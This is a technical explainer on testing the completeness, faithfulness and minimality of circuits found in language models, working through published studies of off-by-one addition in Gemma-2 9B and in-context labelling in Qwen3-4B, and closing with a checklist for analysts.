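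A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. Testing each one takes two runs per prompt, so testing them all on 100 prompts would take over 13 billion forward passes. Analysts have to test a sample instead, and random subsets are a poor choice. If each head has an even chance of being in *K*, only one draw in 128 removes all three name movers and keeps all four S-inhibition heads. Removing whole classes of heads, or searching greedily for the subset with the largest gap, is more likely to find an omission. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit did much better on such tests than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but still failed the hardest ones.

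Even an exhaustive test can miss components whose effects cancel out. Suppose that A contributes 1 to the answer, while two components outside the circuit contribute +0.5 and −0.5. A circuit of A alone then matches the model for every *K*, because the two omitted contributions sum to zero. Patching each omitted component separately would reveal its effect.

### Other measures with the same name

Korznikov and colleagues define completeness as the share of the behaviour that remains after removing the circuit, so 0 is ideal. In their example, a sparse model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability on its own (a faithfulness of 0.95), and zeroing those neurons in the full model leaves 20% of it (a completeness of 0.2), which is a fairly good result. Faithfulness corresponds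 to the subset test when *K* is empty, and completeness to the test when *K* is the whole circuit. The circuit of E and A in the table would get a perfect score on both.

Others call a circuit complete when it reproduces the behaviour on its own, a property also called faithfulness. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) uses the word in this sense, and also when checking that heads chosen on one set of prompts have the same effect on another. Completeness figures from two papers may not be comparable unless each paper removed the same members from the circuit as from the model.

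### Off-by-one addition

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) applied the subset test to a circuit in Gemma-2 9B. It used prompts with wrong sums, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", which the model should continue with 7 if it has picked up the extra 1 from the examples. It compared these with prompts that contain correct sums, where the answer is 6.

Working backwards from the output, they kept heads whose effect exceeded 2% of the difference between the two prompts, which left 18 of the model's 672 heads. In their account, eight of these heads detect in each example that the answer is not the expected one, six carry the "+1" to the end of the prompt, and four help finalise the output. The six heads that carry the "+1" are jointly necessary. Replacing their outputs with those from the correct sums lowered accuracy from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to ordinary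 addition on every test prompt. Replacing six random heads made little difference.

To measure faithfulness, they took the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. This was 7.17 in the model on correct sums and −1.26 on off-by-one sums. With all heads outside the 18 replaced, it was 0.56 on off-by-one sums, so the circuit recovers

$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = 78.4\%$$

of the change. That looks like a good score, but 0.56 is above zero, so on average the circuit alone still favours 6. The model prefers 6 much more strongly after correct sums than it prefers 7 after wrong ones, and a circuit has to recover 85% of the change before its average preference switches to 7.

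Ye and colleagues then removed random and greedily chosen subsets from both the circuit and the model. The two scores rose and fell together, but the model usually kept slightly more of its preference for 7 than the circuit did. They call the circuit partially complete.

The pattern of the gaps helps identify what is missing. The gap is 1.82 with nothing removed. If the omitted heads always contribute the same amount, the gap would stay that size for every *K*. If they are backups, the gap would grow when *K* contains the heads they replace. Removing all six "+1" heads returned both the circuit and the model to ordinary addition, so there is no sign of a backup for them.

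Ye and colleagues looked for the missing heads by adding each head outside the circuit to it, one at a time. Six heads raised recovery by 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points each, and a seventh lowered it by 3.4. Adding all six together brought recovery to 89%, but including the seventh as well brought it down to 82%. A complete circuit has to include the seventh head, even though it makes the circuit less faithful. Two of the six heads that raised recovery fit none of the three groups, so the explanation of the mechanism was incomplete as well as the list of heads.

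### A circuit that outperforms its model

Gao and Gao studied how Qwen3-4B learns to label sentences from twelve examples in its prompt. The labels are arbitrary, such as "foo" and "bar" for the two classes. In their account, about 90 of the model's 1,152 heads, the "readers", retrieve the labels of examples in the same class as the new sentence. Two dozen others, the "brakes", push against the most recent label.

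They tested the circuit at the last token by keeping only its heads and the late MLPs and replacing the output of each remaining head with its output on another prompt. Earlier positions ran as usual, so the test covers how the model retrieves the label but not how it stores the examples. The table gives the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats.

| Heads kept at the last token | Symbol labels (foo/bar) | Rare-word labels (zorp/quil) |
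|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Circuit of 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Circuit of 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |

Gao and Gao report that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin. Here, the heads keep 49% for symbol labels and 59% for rare words, or 60% and 77% with averages as replacement values.

The larger circuit's margin for the right answer is more than twice the intact model's, because the late heads it leaves out reduce that margin on balance. Gao and Gao conclude that this circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, but by the subset test it is further from complete than the smaller one. With nothing removed, the gap on symbol labels is 0.89 for the larger circuit (189 heads) and 0.28 for the smaller one (79 heads).

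The results at the other end of the test look better. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, removing the same 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 and 1.00 on the two kinds of label, almost exactly as much as removing every head. The 189 heads seem to include what the model needs to produce the answer, but not everything that suppresses it.

The choice of replacement values nearly changed the conclusion. In an early version, the values for each prompt came from the next prompt in the dataset, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of invented labels. This gave the excluded heads information about the right answer, and the 79-head circuit appeared to exceed the intact model by 0.49 nats on symbol labels. With properly matched prompts, it fell short by 0.28 nats. Averages over ordinary text erred in the other direction, disrupting the model so much that an earlier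 67-head circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all.

### Grades of minimality

Completeness guards against leaving out components that belong in a circuit, and minimality guards against including unnecessary ones. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four grades of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use a toy model with two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six components that output *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁⊕*x*₂, *x*₁⊕*x*₂ and 0. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. Combining all six outputs with ⊕ gives *x*₂, and a circuit is faithful if combining its members' outputs in the same way always gives *x*₂.

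| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one member whose removal breaks the circuit | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one member breaks it | components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of members breaks it | components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the model is smaller | component 1 |

The second row shows why removing members one at a time is not enough. Components 2 and 3 have the same output and cancel out, so removing either one alone changes the result, but removing both leaves component 1, which is sufficient. Senthil Kumar found exactly minimal circuits by testing every subset. These circuits are subset-minimal, but a smaller circuit made of other edges could still exist.

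Stronger grades of minimality usually require more tests. For a model with *n* components or edges, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log₂ *n* faithfulness tests, while the search for a locally minimal one can take on the order of *n*². GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so the first search would take about 15 tests and the second could take about a billion.

If faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a single pass that tries to drop each component once is enough to produce a subset-minimal circuit. But ordinary faithfulness is not monotonic when some heads work against the answer. For example, the off-by-one circuit meets an 85% target with 24 heads (89%), but adding the seventh extra head lowers its faithfulness to 82%.

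Hadad and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition. The circuit must match the model within a set tolerance for every input in a continuous region, and for every replacement value that inputs from a region at least as large could produce. A verification program combines the circuit and the model into one network and proves a bound on the difference between their outputs. This definition is monotonic if any mixture of component values from different inputs in the region could also come from a single input there, which may not be true of real networks.

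Under a monotonic definition, we can also prove a minimum size for faithful circuits. If removing a set of components from the full model destroys faithfulness, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from that set. If three such sets have no components in common, every faithful circuit must have at least three components, even if the search has not found one that small.

Hadad and colleagues have tested their method only on image models. Circuits chosen by testing sampled inputs met the tolerance throughout the region in 9.5–46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Certified circuits met it in all cases and were slightly larger, but took much longer to find. For handwritten digits, certified circuits averaged 16 neurons and took 612 seconds to find, compared with 13 neurons and 0.3 seconds for circuits chosen by sampling. Verification programs cannot yet handle state-of-the-art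 models.

A proof of this kind covers faithfulness and size, but not completeness. In the two-path model, the circuit that contains only A is faithful and as small as possible, but it fails the subset test. The complete circuit of A and B is not even locally minimal, because removing either path alone leaves it faithful.

Wang and colleagues' version of minimality avoids this conflict. A member *v* passes if removing it changes the circuit's score once some set *K* of other members is gone. B passes because removing it changes the score once A is gone. In the off-by-one circuit, each of the 18 heads had an effect above 2% for some *K*, though Ye and colleagues chose these sets by hand.

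### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Most circuit searches use faithfulness to decide which components to keep, so a flaw in this measure affects every later calculation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of circuits of equal size. The researchers measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts as the similarity between the circuit's output distribution and the model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for a task that involved completing a range of years, how often it answered correctly. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the second set of prompts.

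To rule out faults in search methods, researchers created altered circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones. Four of the known circuits came from published analyses of language models, and ten came from small models built to contain a known mechanism. When replacement values came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4–8% of the pairs of altered circuits for the published tasks and 1–16% for the others. When zeros were used instead, it misranked 53% of the pairs on the years task, and the circuit it ranked higher was 25.5 points less accurate on average. For circuits found by automated methods, including EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, faithfulness misranked 13–24% of pairs with values from other prompts.

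Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the altered inputs that a circuit's components receive when everything else is replaced. A circuit may score well because it works with these inputs, not because it contains the mechanism the intact model uses. When they restored some of the intact model's signals, 96 of 100 misrankings disappeared. They chose these 100 cases because the misranking was persistent, so the result does not show what share of all misrankings have this cause.

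The two measures are likely to disagree somewhat, because a small change in the logits can flip an answer while barely affecting the distribution. The second measure is also taken with the components outside the circuit replaced, so it does not directly measure the intact mechanism either. On the published tasks, the average loss in misranked pairs was only 1–4 points when the replacement values came from other prompts. A small advantage in faithfulness is therefore a weak reason to choose one circuit over another of the same size, especially if the replacement values were zeros. Comparing the circuits' answers on new prompts, and with a second kind of replacement value, is a better way to choose.

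### Diagnosing a small effective subset

When a small subset *K* accounts for most of a circuit's effect, the other members may be unnecessary, or the tests may have missed their role. The table lists five explanations and a test for each.

| Why the other members seem not to matter | Test | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They are padding | Drop them from the circuit and repeat the subset test on what is left | The gaps do not grow |
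| They are hidden backups | Patch *K*, then measure their effects again | Their effects grow |
| They are many small joint contributors | Patch them all together with *K* intact | A large loss, although each single loss is near zero |
| The model needs them on other prompts | Repeat the single and joint tests with new templates, topics and answers | They have an effect on some of the new prompts |
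| The intervention did not engage them | Compare their values on the clean and corrupted prompts, then use a different corrupted prompt | Their values were nearly the same, and an effect appears with the new prompt |

The last row is a sensible place to start because the other tests also depend on the replacement values. In the off-by-one study, for example, some heads perform ordinary addition on both kinds of prompt, so comparing the prompts cannot detect them. Ye and colleagues aimed to explain only the extra 1, but anyone who used their circuit to explain addition would wrongly conclude that these heads are irrelevant.

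The readers in Qwen3-4B contribute jointly. Removing any one of them lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, but removing 20 together lowered it by 0.74 on new prompts, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. For the heads in layers 22 and 23 that were not in the original circuit, the effects of removing each head individually summed to −0.01 on rare-word labels, but removing them all together lowered the margin by 0.36. Some of these heads were harmful when the others were present but not after the others were removed.

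Gao and Gao also tested whether a few strong readers could replace all 20. Removing 17 of them lowered the margin by 0.89 on rare-word labels and 0.50 on symbols. Multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced these losses only to 0.46 and 0.44. The removed readers therefore carry information that the remaining three lack.

Changing the labels revealed circuit members that the first prompts had missed. When the labels were ordinary words such as "animal" and "food", the named heads kept only about a quarter of the example-dependent margin (0.70 of 2.86 nats). Adding 110 heads, found mainly by testing heads on these prompts, raised the amount kept to 2.71 nats. Adding them also raised the circuit's margin on symbol labels from 0.27 to 1.44, although Gao and Gao report that these heads barely matter for symbol labels. The explanations in the table can therefore overlap.

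### A checklist

An analyst can run these checks in order, using the logit difference or a similar continuous measure:

1. **Remove the proposed subset, then the whole circuit, from the full model.** Compare the subset with random sets of the same size from the same circuit. If some of the behaviour remains after removing the whole circuit, find the missing components before calculating anyone's share of the effect.
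2. **Remove the rest of the circuit together.** Do this once with the subset intact and once after patching part of it. Then run the subset test for the proposed subset, for each group of components with a similar role, and for the subsets with the largest gaps that a greedy search can find.
3. **Search for a new circuit after the removal.** Also try deleting only the late members of the subset, because deleting an early component that several paths share disables all of them. Punzo and colleagues' search for a second animacy circuit may have failed for this reason.
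4. **Repeat the first two checks on new prompts.** Keep the members fixed, and change the templates, topics and answer words separately. If the subset fails on one kind of prompt, run a new search there and see which members it adds.
5. **Measure the damage to other tasks.** Include at least one close variant of the target task. Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism at work in base-8 addition and in multiple-choice questions with shifted answer letters, so the off-by-one circuit is not specific to adding 1.
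6. **State the scope of the claim.** Name the model, the prompts and the contrast between them, the type of component, the replacement values, the direction of patching and the share of the effect, along with anything the tests left out. For off-by-one addition, a suitable claim would be: "In Gemma-2 9B, on single-digit sums, six attention heads are jointly necessary for adding the extra 1. A circuit of 18 heads that includes them recovers 78% of the change in logit difference, which is not enough to make 7 the preferred answer on average. The analysis does not cover the MLPs or ordinary addition."
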